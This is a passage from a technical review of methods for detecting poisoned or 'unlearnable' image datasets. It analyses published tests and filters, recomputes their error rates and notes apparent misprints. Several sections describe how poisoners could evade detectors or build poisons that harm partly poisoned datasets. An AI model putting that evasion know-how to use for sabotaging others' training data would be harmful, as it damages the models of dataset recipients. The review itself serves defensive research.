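| Linear | 4 | 5 | 6 | 9 | 11 |
| Two-layer | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| Shift of −0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Shift of +0.5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 10 |

Zhu and colleagues' own count agrees at bounds up to 70%. Above that, it differs by one or two for the linear model and the +0.5 shift. They tried nine bounds on the same datasets they used to report the results, so there is no evidence of how well a 70% bound would work on other datasets. The choice of bound matters a good deal for the two-layer network, which at 90% would miss all six poisoned versions of CIFAR-100.

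An auditor could run both the two-layer network and the −0.5 shift, and flag a dataset if either reading is above 70%. This catches all 30 poisons, but the pairing looks good only because it was chosen with the results already known. Even if the 30 were a random sample of the poisons a recipient might meet, zero misses would be compatible with a miss rate of nearly 10% at 95% confidence. They aren't a random sample, because they come from 13 methods and eight of them were made by variants of error-minimising noise. Using both tests would also add together their chances of flagging clean data.

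Another table in the same paper appears to show a working evasion, though the paper presents it as part of a defence. The researchers added a further perturbation to CIFAR-10 images that already contained error-maximising noise, designing it to be as hard as possible for a two-layer network to learn. The two detection readings fell to 32.53% and 37.81%, low enough to pass as clean. A ResNet-18 trained on those images still reached only 28.74% accuracy on clean test data, so the poison remained effective.

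The column headings may be wrong. They label the readings as coming from the two-layer network and the shifted test, but the figures for the original poison match the linear and two-layer results elsewhere in the paper. The two-layer reading is below 40% either way. The added noise also has a separate limit, so the total change to an image could exceed 8/255. Still, a poisoner who knew about the test could add such noise before releasing the data.

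### Sensitivity to the training recipe

The results depend on how the auditor trains the network, and augmentation matters most. Zhu and colleagues repeated the two-layer test with the stronger augmentation common in contrastive learning, which randomly crops and resizes each image, flips it, changes its colours and sometimes converts it to greyscale.

| Data | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
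| Clean | 27.41% | 10.67% |
| Patchwork noise, 16 regions | 35.20% | 16.57% |
| Error-minimising, sample-wise | 27.28% | 11.25% |
| Robust error-minimising | 27.27% | 11.51% |

The signal disappears for both kinds of error-minimising noise. Patchwork noise leaves a gap of a few points from the clean figure, but nobody could use it without knowing that figure in advance. Moving the bound would not be enough to fix this, because the poisoned CIFAR-10 readings for error-minimising noise are slightly below the clean one.

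Strong augmentation also weakens the poison. A ResNet-18 trained with it on images containing error-minimising noise reached 75.62% accuracy on clean test images, compared with 10.09% under ordinary training. An auditor who used strong augmentation throughout would therefore pass the dataset and get a usable model, but its accuracy would be about 19 percentage points lower than clean data normally allows.

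According to the same paper, milder augmentation with random crops and flips can easily break the linear separability that the linear model relies on. This is presumably because crops and flips move the noise to pixel positions with different weights.

With too little augmentation, the two-layer test may make the opposite error and flag a clean dataset as poisoned. For CIFAR-10, the network has 3,072 hidden units and about 9.5 million parameters, so it could memorise many of the 50,000 training images, clean or not, if trained long enough on the same unaltered pictures. Random crops and flips prevent this by giving the network a slightly different version of each picture every time.

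The researchers seem to have trained the two networks differently. On clean TinyImageNet, the linear model fits 49.38% of the training images and the two-layer network only 7.24%. A two-layer network can represent anything a linear model can, because its hidden layer can copy the pixels to the next layer, so the difference must come from training. The default set-up for TinyImageNet included crops, flips, colour changes and blanked-out squares, and the researchers most likely used this augmentation for the two-layer network but not for the linear model. The paper gives a learning rate for each test but not the number of training passes, which strongly affects a network's accuracy on its own training images.

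The shifted test is also sensitive to a setting, the size of the shift. With a shift of +0.2 instead of +0.5, clean CIFAR-10 gives 75.69%, which is above the bound, and error-minimising noise gives 100.0%. Zhu and colleagues use 0.5 because they recommend a shift of half the data's range. This works on their three datasets, but very dark or very bright images, such as X-rays or scanned documents, might need a different shift.

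A high reading also does not predict how much damage to expect. Random class-wise noise gives at least 99% on all four tests on CIFAR-10. A ResNet-18 trained on this data reaches only 11.02% accuracy on clean test images, but a DenseNet-121, another common image network, reaches 80.63% with the same data and schedule. The gap is similar for autoregressive noise, at 17.18% and 82.51%. The tests detect an easy pattern that follows the labels, but a network's design and training determine whether it learns that pattern instead of the image content.

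### Partly poisoned datasets

All the results so far are for datasets in which every image is poisoned. Zhu and colleagues also tested the −0.5 shift on CIFAR-10 with smaller fractions of the images poisoned.

| Poison | 100% | 80% | 60% | 40% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random class-wise | 100.0% | 86.24% | 77.53% | 65.92% | 53.07% |
| Patchwork, 16 regions | 99.98% | 87.15% | 78.77% | 70.53% | 57.90% |
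| Error-minimising, sample-wise | 97.85% | 85.06% | 73.66% | 71.59% | 70.73% |
| Error-minimising, class-wise | 100.0% | 85.38% | 75.18% | 62.07% | 53.44% |
| Robust error-minimising | 99.10% | 86.71% | 73.06% | 60.92% | 51.52% |

The test flags all five poisons at a ratio of 60%, two at 40% and one at 20%. The margin is less than two points for both detections at 40% and less than one point for the detection at 20%.

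Simple arithmetic explains most of the decline. A random split puts the same share of poison into the validation part as into the training part. If the network gets nearly all the poisoned validation images right and does as well on the clean ones as it would after clean training, the reading for a poison ratio r is

$$\text{reading} \approx r\,a_{\text{poisoned}} + (1-r)\,a_{\text{clean}}$$

where the two values of a are the readings for fully poisoned and fully clean data. With 99% and 49%, the formula gives 79% at a ratio of 60% and 69% at a ratio of 40%. Most of the measured values are a few points lower. The formula crosses the 70% bound at a ratio of about 42%, and below that the test should usually pass the dataset, however strong the poison.

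Sample-wise error-minimising noise does not follow the pattern. Its reading drops by 24 points as the poisoning ratio falls from 100% to 60%, then by three points from 60% to 20%. It would have to drop by more than another 20 points to reach the clean value. The paper gives a single figure for each combination and no explanation, so the detection at 20% is weak evidence that the test can find such small shares.

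The poisoning ratio at which a test starts to work also depends on the dataset. Clean data give lower readings on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet than on CIFAR-10, which makes complete poisoning more obvious but partial poisoning harder to find, because the clean images pull the average down further. By the same formula, the −0.5 shift would need an estimated ratio of about 49% on CIFAR-100 and 58% on TinyImageNet, though the measurements cover only CIFAR-10. Checking the accuracy of each class separately might work better when the poison is concentrated. If one class in ten carries all of it, the overall reading would be about 54%, but the poisoned class should stand out.

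How much these misses matter depends on whether partial poisoning does harm. Zhu and colleagues say that unlearnable examples work only when all the training data are poisoned, which is consistent with Yu and colleagues' finding that poisoning 20% of the images did no damage. However, *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) presents a poison that does harm when only part of the data is poisoned. A network trained on the clean half of a dataset reached 91.16% test accuracy, and adding unlearnable examples to that half lowered it to 69.68%. A poisoning ratio of one half is close to the limit of what the shifted test can detect on CIFAR-10, so a poison of this kind could lower the accuracy of a recipient's model by more than 20 points even if the test barely flags the dataset or fails to flag it.

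### The cost of running the tests

Zhu and colleagues give no running times for either test, but the designs allow a rough comparison. The usual small-image version of ResNet-18 needs about 555 million multiplications to produce a prediction for one CIFAR-sized image. The two-layer network needs about 9.5 million, a sixtieth as many, and the linear model about 31,000. Running times would differ by less, because loading and augmenting an image takes the same time whichever model receives it.

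The shifted test trains a ResNet-18 on most of the dataset, so it takes about as much compute as an ordinary ResNet-18 training run. Trying both shifts doubles that. The test saves no compute for a recipient who intended to train a ResNet-18 anyway, and it adds relatively little only when used as a check before training a much larger model.

The defence in the same paper trains a two-layer network, uses it to generate noise and then trains a ResNet-18 for 200 passes over the data. The whole procedure takes about 80 minutes on CIFAR-10 with a single NVIDIA 3090 graphics card, so ordinary training of a ResNet-18 for 200 passes must take less time. At this scale, hardly anyone needs to limit an audit to save computing time.

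The two-layer test becomes impractical on larger images, where an audit that needs little computation would be most useful. The hidden layer has as many units as an image has pixel values, so the number of weights grows with the square of that number, reaching about 151 million for TinyImageNet. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the hidden layer would need almost 23 billion weights, or about 90 gigabytes at 32-bit precision. An auditor would have to shrink the images or use a narrower layer. Either might well work, but shrinking averages neighbouring pixels and could remove the noise, and the published results don't cover a narrower layer.

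Training speed might offer a signal that takes less computation to obtain. In the researchers' learning curves, a ResNet-18 on poisoned data reached 100% training accuracy even at a learning rate of 0.0001, which was too low for the same model to learn clean CIFAR-10 properly. An auditor could train at a low learning rate and check whether training accuracy rises suspiciously fast in the first few passes through the data. The researchers describe this behaviour but didn't turn it into a test or measure its errors.

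### Replication

A limited search found no independent replication of either test from 2025 or 2026. Later papers on unlearnable examples, including *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?* (2025) and *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2026), cite the work, but citing it does not verify its numbers. Zhu, Miao and colleagues report 56.15% accuracy for two-layer networks on clean test images. This is close to the 57.33% training accuracy in the detection paper, which makes the clean baseline more believable. However, the two teams share two members, and one figure is test accuracy while the other is training accuracy.

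Zhu and colleagues have published their code, so a replication on CIFAR-10 would take few resources. Anyone attempting one will have to determine which procedure produced the results for shifted data. The paper's test shifts the training images, but one table describes shifting the validation images instead, and nine of its ten figures for shifted data are identical to those reported elsewhere in the paper for the original test.

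Earlier measurements by Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, made on whole images, come closer to an independent check of the linear model. Applying the 70% bound to both groups' figures gives matching verdicts for clean CIFAR-10 and for three of the four poisons compared earlier, including autoregressive noise, which the test misses in both cases. The verdicts differ for NTGA because the two groups' linear fits fall on opposite sides of the bound.

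## Experiments that pick poisoned items out of a mixed dataset

A recipient who learns that part of a dataset is poisoned still has to decide which images to keep. The whole-dataset tests give no help with that, and at low poison ratios they usually pass the dataset anyway. The main per-sample filter built for unlearnable examples is Iterative Filtering, which dates from August 2024. Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearnable Examples Detection via Iterative Filtering*, describe it as the first method for identifying such images. (This is a different group from the one behind the shortcut explanation, whose first author is also called Yu.)

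### Learning speed as a signal

Iterative Filtering relies on networks learning poisoned images sooner than clean ones. To show this, Yu, Zheng and colleagues mixed equal numbers of poisoned and clean images, trained a classifier on a random half of the mixture and tested it on the other half after each pass through the data. For both error-minimising noise and the one-pixel shortcut, accuracy on the unseen poisoned images came close to 100% within a few passes, while accuracy on the unseen clean images rose slowly. The unseen poisoned images carried the same kind of noise as the poisoned images in the training half.

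Early in training, the images that the network labels correctly are probably poisoned, and the rest are probably clean. The signal is imperfect because some clean images are also easy to learn. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) describes the same difficulty with backdoors. Networks generally learn poisoned samples more easily, but some clean samples have a similar loss, so no fixed loss threshold separates the two precisely.

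Iterative Filtering sharpens the signal by repetition. For a dataset with C classes, it works as follows:

1. Split the dataset at random into two halves.
2. Train a new ResNet-18 on one half and stop early. The network has 2C output classes, though only the first C are in use at the start.
3. Test the network on the other half. If it misclassifies an image that still has its original label y, change the label to y + C.
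4. Put the halves back together and repeat from step 1.
5. Once, after several rounds, try to retrieve poisoned images that have moved by mistake. Train a network with only C classes on the images that still have their original labels, run it on the relabelled images, and restore the original label wherever the network predicts it.
6. Stop when a round relabels no more than 2% of the dataset. Flag the images that still have their original labels and pass the rest as clean.

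The extra classes make the clean images easier to separate. Frogs are class 6 in CIFAR-10, so a clean frog that the network misclassifies moves to class 16. The next network has to distinguish class 6 from class 16, and the main systematic difference between them is the noise. It therefore tends to misclassify any remaining clean frogs as class 16, so they move too.

The published pseudocode appears to reverse the condition in step 3, relabelling the images that the network classifies correctly. That can't be intended, because the algorithm returns the relabelled images as the clean set, so it would return the poison. In the prose description, the misclassified images are relabelled, and a misprinted equals sign would explain the difference. The pseudocode also appears to run the retrieval in the first round and then end the loop, whereas the prose puts it after several rounds. Anyone reimplementing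 the method should follow the prose, but will have to choose which round to run the retrieval in.

The repetition can also reinforce early mistakes. If few images are poisoned, the first networks have too few examples of the noise to learn it, so they misclassify poisoned images and move them to the extra classes. Later networks train on those wrong labels. The retrieval step is meant to correct this, but it runs only once.

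### The test design and the borrowed baselines

Yu, Zheng and colleagues tested five poisons on CIFAR-10: error-minimising noise, its robust variant, autoregressive noise, linearly separable synthetic noise and the one-pixel shortcut. They used poison ratios of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. On CIFAR-100 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, they left out robust and autoregressive noise, which were the two hardest poisons to detect on CIFAR-10. They give one figure for each combination and don't report how much it varies between runs.

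Since they knew of no earlier filter for unlearnable examples, they compared their method with two defences against backdoors. Deep k-NN looks for images whose features don't fit with those of their nearest neighbours. TeCo corrupts an image in several ways, such as blurring, and measures how consistently the network's prediction changes as the corruption gets worse.

TeCo's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was between 48.5% and 56.6% throughout, hardly better than chance. The researchers suggest that this is because a backdoor trigger changes the network's prediction for an image, whereas unlearnable noise doesn't have to.

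A strong result on backdoors is therefore little reason to expect success with unlearnable examples. *SCR* (2026), a newer backdoor filter, detects at least 98% of the poisoned samples in every setting tested, with a mean false positive rate below 2% on each of three datasets, but these results cover only backdoors.

### What the printed error rates measure

The paper reports a false acceptance rate (FAR) and a false rejection rate (FRR) for each experiment, and ranks methods by the average of the two, the half total error rate. Its formulas define FAR as the share of clean images the method flags and FRR as the share of poisoned images it misses. The printed numbers for Iterative Filtering don't fit these definitions.

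With 20% of CIFAR-10 poisoned by error-minimising noise, the table gives an accuracy of 83.3%, a FAR of 5.7% and an FRR of 17.1%. Under the stated definitions, the errors would be 5.7% of the clean 80% plus 17.1% of the poisoned 20%. That is about 8% of the dataset, so accuracy would be about 92%, not 83.3%.

The numbers do fit if FAR is the false discovery rate D, the clean share of the flagged images, and FRR is the false omission rate O, the poisoned share of the passed images. For a poison ratio r, the share f of the dataset that the method flags and the share m of the poison that it misses are then

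$$f = \frac{r - O}{1 - D - O}, \qquad m = \frac{(1-f)\,O}{r}$$

With the figures above, f is about 3.8% and m about 82%. In a dataset of 50,000 images, 10,000 of them poisoned, the filter would flag about 1,880 images and miss about 8,230 of the poisoned ones. The errors now give an accuracy of 83.3%, which matches the printed figure. Under the same reading, the calculated accuracy is within 0.3 points of the printed one in every other CIFAR-10 row except autoregressive noise at 20%, where f can't be determined because of rounding.

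The next table gives the error rates that follow from this reading. They are calculated from the published table, and the paper does not report them itself. The first number in each cell is the share of poisoned images that the filter misses, and the second is the share of clean images that it flags.

| Poison (CIFAR-10) | 20% ratio | 40% ratio | 60% ratio | 80% ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising | 82% / 0.3% | 28% / 0.0% | 2.5% / 6% | 0.2% / 9% |
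| One-pixel shortcut | 42% / 0.7% | 17% / 0.3% | 5.6% / 3% | 4.9% / 0.4% |
| Linearly separable synthetic | 93% / 3% | 48% / 1% | 5.8% / 6% | 1.6% / 13% |
| Robust error-minimising | 98% / 1% | 42% / 2% | 7.3% / 26% | 2.4% / 38% |
| Autoregressive | about 98% / 2% | about 100% / 0% | 98% / 0.4% | 1.6% / 82% |

When 20% of the dataset is poisoned, the filter finds more than half the poisoned items only for the one-pixel shortcut. For three of the other poisons, its accuracy is below the 80% that a filter would get by passing everything. When 60% is poisoned, it misses only 2.5% to 7.3% of the poisoned items for four poisons, but it still misses 98% for autoregressive noise.

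The filter's reported accuracy of 82.4% on autoregressive noise when 80% of the images are poisoned is weak evidence of detection, because flagging every image would score 80%. The filter flags about 95% of the dataset, including 82% of the clean images. With robust error-minimising noise at the same poisoning rate, it flags fewer clean images, but deleting everything it flags would still remove more than a third of them.

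The published half total error rate for Iterative Filtering on CIFAR-10 averages 17.5%. Error rates recomputed from the paper's own definitions average about 24%. Random guessing gives 50%.

The baselines' two columns also seem to be swapped. TeCo's FAR for error-minimising noise is 19.5%, 40.3%, 59.6% and 79.8% at the four poison ratios, almost exactly matching the ratios. If a method flags images at random, the poisoned share of the images it passes equals the poison ratio, so these numbers must be false omission rates. In the Iterative Filtering rows, the FAR column holds false discovery rates.

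Correcting for this changes at least one ranking. At a 20% ratio of error-minimising noise, Deep k-NN appears to catch about 94% of the poison while flagging about 65% of the clean images. Its corrected half total error rate is therefore about 35%, against about 41% for Iterative Filtering, although the paper reports 38.6% and 11.4% respectively. Neither method would be much use to someone who wants to keep the clean data. At ratios of 40% and above, Iterative Filtering performs much better on every poison except autoregressive noise.

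### Other datasets and the method's components

Recomputing the misses for the two 100-class datasets gives very different results at the lowest ratio.

| Poison missed at a 20% ratio | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising | 82% | 83% | 6% |
| One-pixel shortcut | 42% | 89% | 21% |
| Linearly separable synthetic | 93% | 99% | 38% |

The number of classes can't explain the difference, because CIFAR-100 has as many as the ImageNet subset. Image size may be the reason, since larger images have more pixels to carry noise, though this wouldn't apply to the one-pixel shortcut. The filter may do better on realistic photographs than its CIFAR results suggest, but it also flags more clean images on the ImageNet subset, about 7% for error-minimising noise at a 20% ratio.

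The averages printed for CIFAR-100 are wrong because they repeat the ImageNet row for all three methods. For Iterative Filtering, the printed mean half total error rate is 7.9%, but the twelve CIFAR-100 values above it average 14.2%, before any correction of what they measure.

Yu, Zheng and colleagues also tested the method on error-minimising noise and the one-pixel shortcut with one part removed at a time. Removing the extra classes hurt performance most, raising the average reported half total error rate from 4.5% to 11.1% for the noise and from 6.3% to 12.1% for the shortcut.

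Early stopping and retrieval are harder to justify when fewer images are poisoned. With error-minimising noise in 40% of the images, the full method is 88.9% accurate, but accuracy rises to 96.5% without early stopping and 94.5% without retrieval. An auditor who expects a minority of the images to be poisoned might therefore get better results by training the networks for longer. The researchers did not repeat this comparison at 20%, where the filter most needs improvement.

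A limited search found no independent replication of Iterative Filtering. Detection in general seems to have received little attention. *SoK* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reviews 187 works on making data unlearnable and making models forget, but its taxonomy has no category for detecting unlearnable data.

### What a missed item costs

Yu, Zheng and colleagues defend the weak results at a 20% ratio by arguing that so little poison hardly affects test accuracy. The evidence supports this for the poisons they tested. In *Unlearnable Examples*, Huang and colleagues compared networks trained on partly poisoned CIFAR-10 with ones trained on the clean part alone. In *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026) later measured accuracy under eight poisons, including a new one made using only a linear classifier.

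| Training data (CIFAR-10) | 20% ratio | 40% ratio | 60% ratio | 80% ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed, sample-wise error-minimising noise (*Unlearnable Examples*) | 94.38% | 93.10% | 91.90% | 86.85% |
| Clean part alone (*Unlearnable Examples*) | 93.75% | 92.56% | 89.77% | 84.30% |
| Mixed, most harmful of eight poisons (Liu and colleagues) | 91.18% | 89.14% | 83.13% | 79.80% |
| Mixed, least harmful of eight poisons (Liu and colleagues) | 91.99% | 91.13% | 89.71% | 85.70% |

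Even when 80% of the images are poisoned, accuracy stays far above the 9% to 30% that these poisons cause when they cover every image, because the clean fifth of CIFAR-10 is enough to train a decent classifier. Networks trained on the mixture also do slightly better than those trained on the clean part alone, so removing all the poisoned images with a perfect filter would lower accuracy by 0.6 points when 20% of the images are poisoned and by 2.6 points when 80% are.

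That comparison slightly favours the mixture, since a larger dataset gives the network more training steps per pass. Liu and colleagues controlled for this by resampling the clean images until the two datasets were the same size. With their own poison, the two networks then had similar accuracy at every poisoning ratio, so the poisoned images added almost nothing. Accuracy fell sharply for both networks only when the ratio went above 80%.

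They also offer a theoretical explanation. Let g be the average gradient of the loss on the clean images, η the learning rate and α the poison ratio. If g is at right angles to the average gradient from the poisoned images throughout training, each training step lowers the clean loss by about

$$\eta\,(1-\alpha)\,\|g\|^2$$

The poisoned images enter this formula only through α, which slows learning as a lower learning rate would. The formula is a first-order approximation, accurate only for small steps. The theorem assumes that the poisons' gradients are at right angles to the clean ones. It doesn't limit what a poisoner can do, since a more harmful poison would have to violate that assumption.

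If deleting the flagged images doesn't help, a recipient can try to repair them. Yu, Zheng and colleagues did this with DiffPure, which adds random noise to an image and then uses a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, to remove both the noise and the poison. The figures are averages over the five poisons on CIFAR-10.

| Treatment before training | 60% ratio | 80% ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.78% | 87.47% |
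| Purify every image | 85.64% | 85.91% |
| Purify only the flagged images | 92.17% | 90.61% |

The gain from filtering and purifying is 0.4 points at 60% and 3.1 points at 80%. The gain at 60% is too small to mean much, because single training runs can vary by more than that, and in Liu and colleagues' results for robust error-minimising noise, accuracy is almost four points higher at a 70% ratio than at 60%. The gain at 80% is more convincing. The filter flags many clean images at that ratio and accuracy still improves, which shows that false positives do less harm when the recipient repairs images than when they delete them.

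Partial poisoning can do harm that test accuracy doesn't measure. Liu and colleagues tested how well partly poisoned networks resist the fast gradient sign method, an attack that shifts every pixel value slightly in the direction that raises the network's loss. They poisoned half of CIFAR-10 with their own noise and trained a network on the mixture. A shift of 1/255 cut its accuracy from 89.73% to 45.33%. The same shift cut the accuracy of a network trained only on clean images from 87.69% to 59.69%.

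At the same ratio, all eight poisons made networks more vulnerable, with extra losses of 9.6 to 25.4 points for a shift of 1/255. At a ratio of 10%, the researchers' own poison made almost no difference for a shift of that size. Someone who trains on a half-poisoned dataset could therefore get a model that scores well on ordinary test images but is unusually easy to attack.

Missed poisoned items also matter more when they belong to the same class, as with the single poisoned class and the 50 faces described earlier. *Unlearnable Examples* reports similar damage from error-minimising noise to CIFAR-10's bird class and to a small group of faces.

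Liu and colleagues found the same pattern for birds with their newer noise, and *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026) reports that networks mistake poisoned classes for clean ones but rarely the reverse. The experiments on Iterative Filtering vary the overall poisoning ratio but don't cover poison concentrated in a few classes. If a filter missed most of a small, concentrated poison, the model could become useless for the people or objects in those classes while its average accuracy barely changed.

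### Poisons designed for partial datasets

The argument that undetected poisoned images do little harm depends on the older poisons, whose makers expected to alter the whole dataset. Several later attacks are designed for recipients who mix the poisoned images with clean ones.

*Beyond Full Poisoning* (Yu and Sakuma, 2025) describes a poisoning method that first appeared in July 2024. The poisoner trains a deliberately bad model, the destination model, on a mixture of clean images and images with random wrong labels. The poisoner then trains a second model on a mixture in which the poisoned images have correct labels but carry noise, and adjusts the noise at each training step to bring this model's parameters closer to those of the destination model. The noise is meant to do the same damage as wrong labels.

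The poisoner doesn't need the victim's clean images, only others from the same distribution. The table gives accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test images. A model trained only on clean data reaches 94.2%.

| Perturbation budget | 20% ratio | 40% ratio | 60% ratio | 80% ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 93.5% | 92.3% | 91.3% | 90.9% |
| 16/255 | 92.7% | 91.1% | 83.9% | 78.0% |
| 25/255 | 88.4% | 72.0% | 64.1% | 60.2% |

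At the usual perturbation budget, the attack does no more harm than older poisons. It becomes effective at about three times that budget (25/255), where each pixel value may change by almost 10% of its range and people are more likely to notice. At 25/255, with 40% of the images poisoned, seven older attacks left accuracy at 91.9% or higher, about 20 points above the accuracy under the new attack.

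Yu and Sakuma tried checking each source of data separately, but did not test a per-sample filter. The recipient trains one model per source and looks for models with very low test accuracy. This reportedly detected the poisoned sources every time, since a model trained on a fully poisoned source has no clean images to learn from (a model trained only on this poison scored 19.4%). The check requires a clean test set, a separate training run for each source and a record of each image's source. A contributor could probably defeat it by mixing clean images into the poisoned batch.

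Another newer attack has a much smaller effect. *When Priors Backfire* (2026) reports slightly lower accuracy than clean training at ratios of 10%, 20% and 30%.

The 21-point accuracy drop on a half-poisoned CIFAR-10, described earlier, is the strongest evidence against the argument. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports this drop at the usual budget of 8/255. Adding images with error-minimising noise to the same clean half instead raised accuracy by about one point.

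Bayes error is the lowest error rate any classifier can achieve on a given distribution. Zhang, Sun and colleagues estimate it from how well each image's neighbours predict its label, so an image on the border between cats and dogs adds much more to the estimate than one surrounded by its own class. They measure closeness using the features of a trained ResNet-18, then adjust the pixels so that neighbourhoods contain a greater mix of classes. On CIFAR-10 this raised the estimated Bayes error from 0.0565 to 0.2453.

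The theorem behind the word "provable" in the title guarantees only that, with small enough steps, the estimated Bayes error of the altered training data won't fall. It doesn't guarantee a drop in accuracy on clean test data, whose own Bayes error hasn't changed. For example, randomly giving 20% of a dataset wrong labels would also raise its Bayes error, but the best classifier for that dataset could still be the correct one. The evidence for harm is therefore the measured accuracy. Liu and colleagues did not include this attack among the eight poisons they tested two months later, and they write that no existing method can stop a network from learning from the remaining clean images. That claim is hard to reconcile with a 21-point loss.

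This kind of noise could also be a problem for Iterative Filtering, which assumes that networks learn poisoned images first. Noise that mixes the classes together is meant to make labels harder to predict, whereas error-minimising noise makes them easier. If networks learn the class-mixing images late, the filter would relabel them in its first rounds and pass them as clean. A network might instead find some regularity in the noise and learn it quickly, as happens with error-maximising noise. Running the filter on a half-poisoned CIFAR-10 would show which happens, but neither group reports trying this.

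## Poisons outside the detectors' assumptions

Every detector described so far depends on some trait of the poison. The two-layer network works if a small model can fit the noise, the brightness shift works if the noise survives it, and Iterative Filtering works if networks learn poisoned images first. Detectors miss poisons that lack the trait they depend on. For example, the two-layer network misses contrastive poison, and the −0.5 brightness shift misses convolution-based poison. Few researchers have tested detectors on poisons they weren't designed to catch, although those results matter more than results on the intended poisons because a dataset's recipient rarely knows which poison to expect.

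### A detector for one family

Convolution-based poison blurs every image of a class with the same random filter. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting and Corrupting Convolution-based Unlearnable Examples*, built a per-sample filter for this family, the Edge Pixel-based Detector. (They are not the group behind the survey of unlearnable data, whose first author is also called Li.) They had noticed that the blurred images tend to be darker along their borders. The detector works as follows:

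1. In each of the three colour channels, add up the pixel values along the top, bottom, left and right edges of the image, which gives twelve sums.
2. Multiply each sum by a learned weight, add the results together and add a learned constant.
3. Label the image convolution-based if this score is 0 or more, and "other" if it is below 0.

The weights come from a linear support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups of examples with a flat boundary placed as far from both as possible.

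Li and colleagues don't explain the dark borders, but the usual way of filtering an image would produce them. A filter replaces each pixel with a weighted sum of itself and its neighbours. At the border, some of those neighbours lie outside the image, and software commonly fills them in with zeros, which are black. With an even blur over three by three pixels, three of the nine values along an edge come from outside, so a uniformly bright image keeps only two thirds of its brightness there. If this is the cause, the detector responds to a by-product of the filtering, while the damage comes from the class-specific blur. The detector might then miss the same poison if it were applied with different software.

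Li and colleagues tested the detector on datasets of 50,000 images, each dataset split equally among six poisons. Three were always convolution-based: the original version and two that the researchers designed, one blurring only horizontally and the other only vertically. The other three came from a pool of nine that included error-minimising noise, autoregressive noise and the one-pixel shortcut. Accuracy was between 87.63% and 90.94% on four CIFAR-10 mixtures, with about 6,200 images misclassified in the worst case. It was at least 99.89% on three mixtures from a 20-class ImageNet subset with images of 64 by 64 pixels. The paper doesn't explain why accuracy is so much higher on the larger images.

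The paper doesn't report false positive and false negative rates separately, but half of each mixture is convolution-based, so the two rates must add up to twice the overall error, or between 18% and 25% in total on CIFAR-10. The errors could be mostly misses, mostly false alarms or an even split. The paper also reports the area under the ROC curve, which normally summarises performance over all thresholds, but every value matches the accuracy to within rounding. Computing the area from yes-or-no verdicts instead of scores gives this result on an evenly split dataset, so the area probably adds no information.

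None of the mixtures contains clean images, so every false positive in these experiments is an image with some other poison, and the share of ordinary photographs that the detector would flag is unknown. An image labelled "other" isn't necessarily clean either, because Li and colleagues didn't try to separate clean images from other poisons. They wanted to choose images for a repair that resamples each pixel at a small random offset. The repair raised the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with convolution-based poison from 26.49% to 71.90%. The detector can therefore help someone who already knows that a dataset is poisoned decide how to treat it, but it can't determine whether a dataset is poisoned.

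One of the whole-dataset tests from Zhu and colleagues, the two-layer network, flags CIFAR-10 with convolution-based poisoning. Li and colleagues therefore understate what these tests can detect when they describe them as limited to poisons with bounded noise.

Convolution-based poison is also much less effective when its changes are kept small. Liu and colleagues measured an average change of about 22/255 per pixel value in the original version. When they clipped the changes to the usual 8/255, a ResNet-18 trained on the result reached 87.45% accuracy on clean test images, compared with 24.74% for the unclipped poison. A poisoner who uses this family has to alter the images heavily, so a detector built for other traces of blurring might well succeed where the border sums fail.

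### Recognising the output of known tools

A detector for a different kind of protected image scores much higher. Glaze and Nightshade are public tools that artists use to perturb their pictures before putting them online. Both target models that generate images from text. Glaze is meant to stop a model from imitating an artist's style, and Nightshade is meant to make it learn false associations between words and pictures. *LightShed*, a paper from the 2025 USENIX Security Symposium, presents a method that recognises these images and removes the perturbation. On Nightshade it reports a true positive rate of 99.98% and a true negative rate of 100%, so it missed 2 in 10,000 poisoned images and flagged no clean ones.

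The method relies on the tools being publicly available. Anyone can run a tool on clean pictures and keep both versions of each, building a large training set with perfectly reliable labels. According to the University of Cambridge, where one of the developers was a PhD student, the method first checks an image for known poisoning techniques, then learns the characteristics of the perturbations from publicly available poisoned examples, and finally removes the poison. The method also benefits from the perturbations being far from random. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (Martin, Chan and Ma, 2025) analyses those of Glaze and Nightshade as structured patterns.

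A detector trained on the output of particular tools only has to separate that output from clean images. It can do this with any feature that works, such as a texture that one tool leaves behind, so a new poison without that texture may get the same score as a clean photograph. The reported miss rate is an average over images from the known tool, so it puts no limit on the miss rate for an unknown one. If half the poisoned images in a dataset came from a new tool and the detector missed all of them, its overall miss rate would be about 50%, even though its score on the known tool was still 99.98%.

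The high score may partly carry over to a new family of tools. Tools with similar aims may leave similar traces, and *LightShed* calls its method generalisable and reports success against several protection schemes. Leaving one tool out of training and testing only on its output would measure how well the detector handles a new family. A good result would apply only to tools of the same general kind. It would not extend to unlearnable examples, because a detector that judges one picture at a time can't determine whether a pattern follows the labels across a dataset.

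The usefulness of such a detector depends on who poisoned the data. Artists mostly use Glaze and Nightshade without modifying them, so a detector for those tools is useful to someone who collects art from the web. Most methods for making unlearnable examples also have public code, and an auditor could train a similar detector on a dozen of them. That detector would protect much less against a saboteur, who can use a newer method.

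### Unlearnable examples from 2026

Three papers from 2026 describe poisons that differ in useful ways from those used to test the detectors. None appears to report running a detector on its own poison.

*Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, published by Liu and colleagues in January, makes noise with nothing more than a linear classifier f. They train f on the clean images, hold it fixed, and then adjust the noise δ for each image x with label y to lower

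$$\lambda\, L_{\mathrm{CE}}\big(f(\delta),\,y\big) + (1-\lambda)\, L_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(x-\delta),\,u\big)$$

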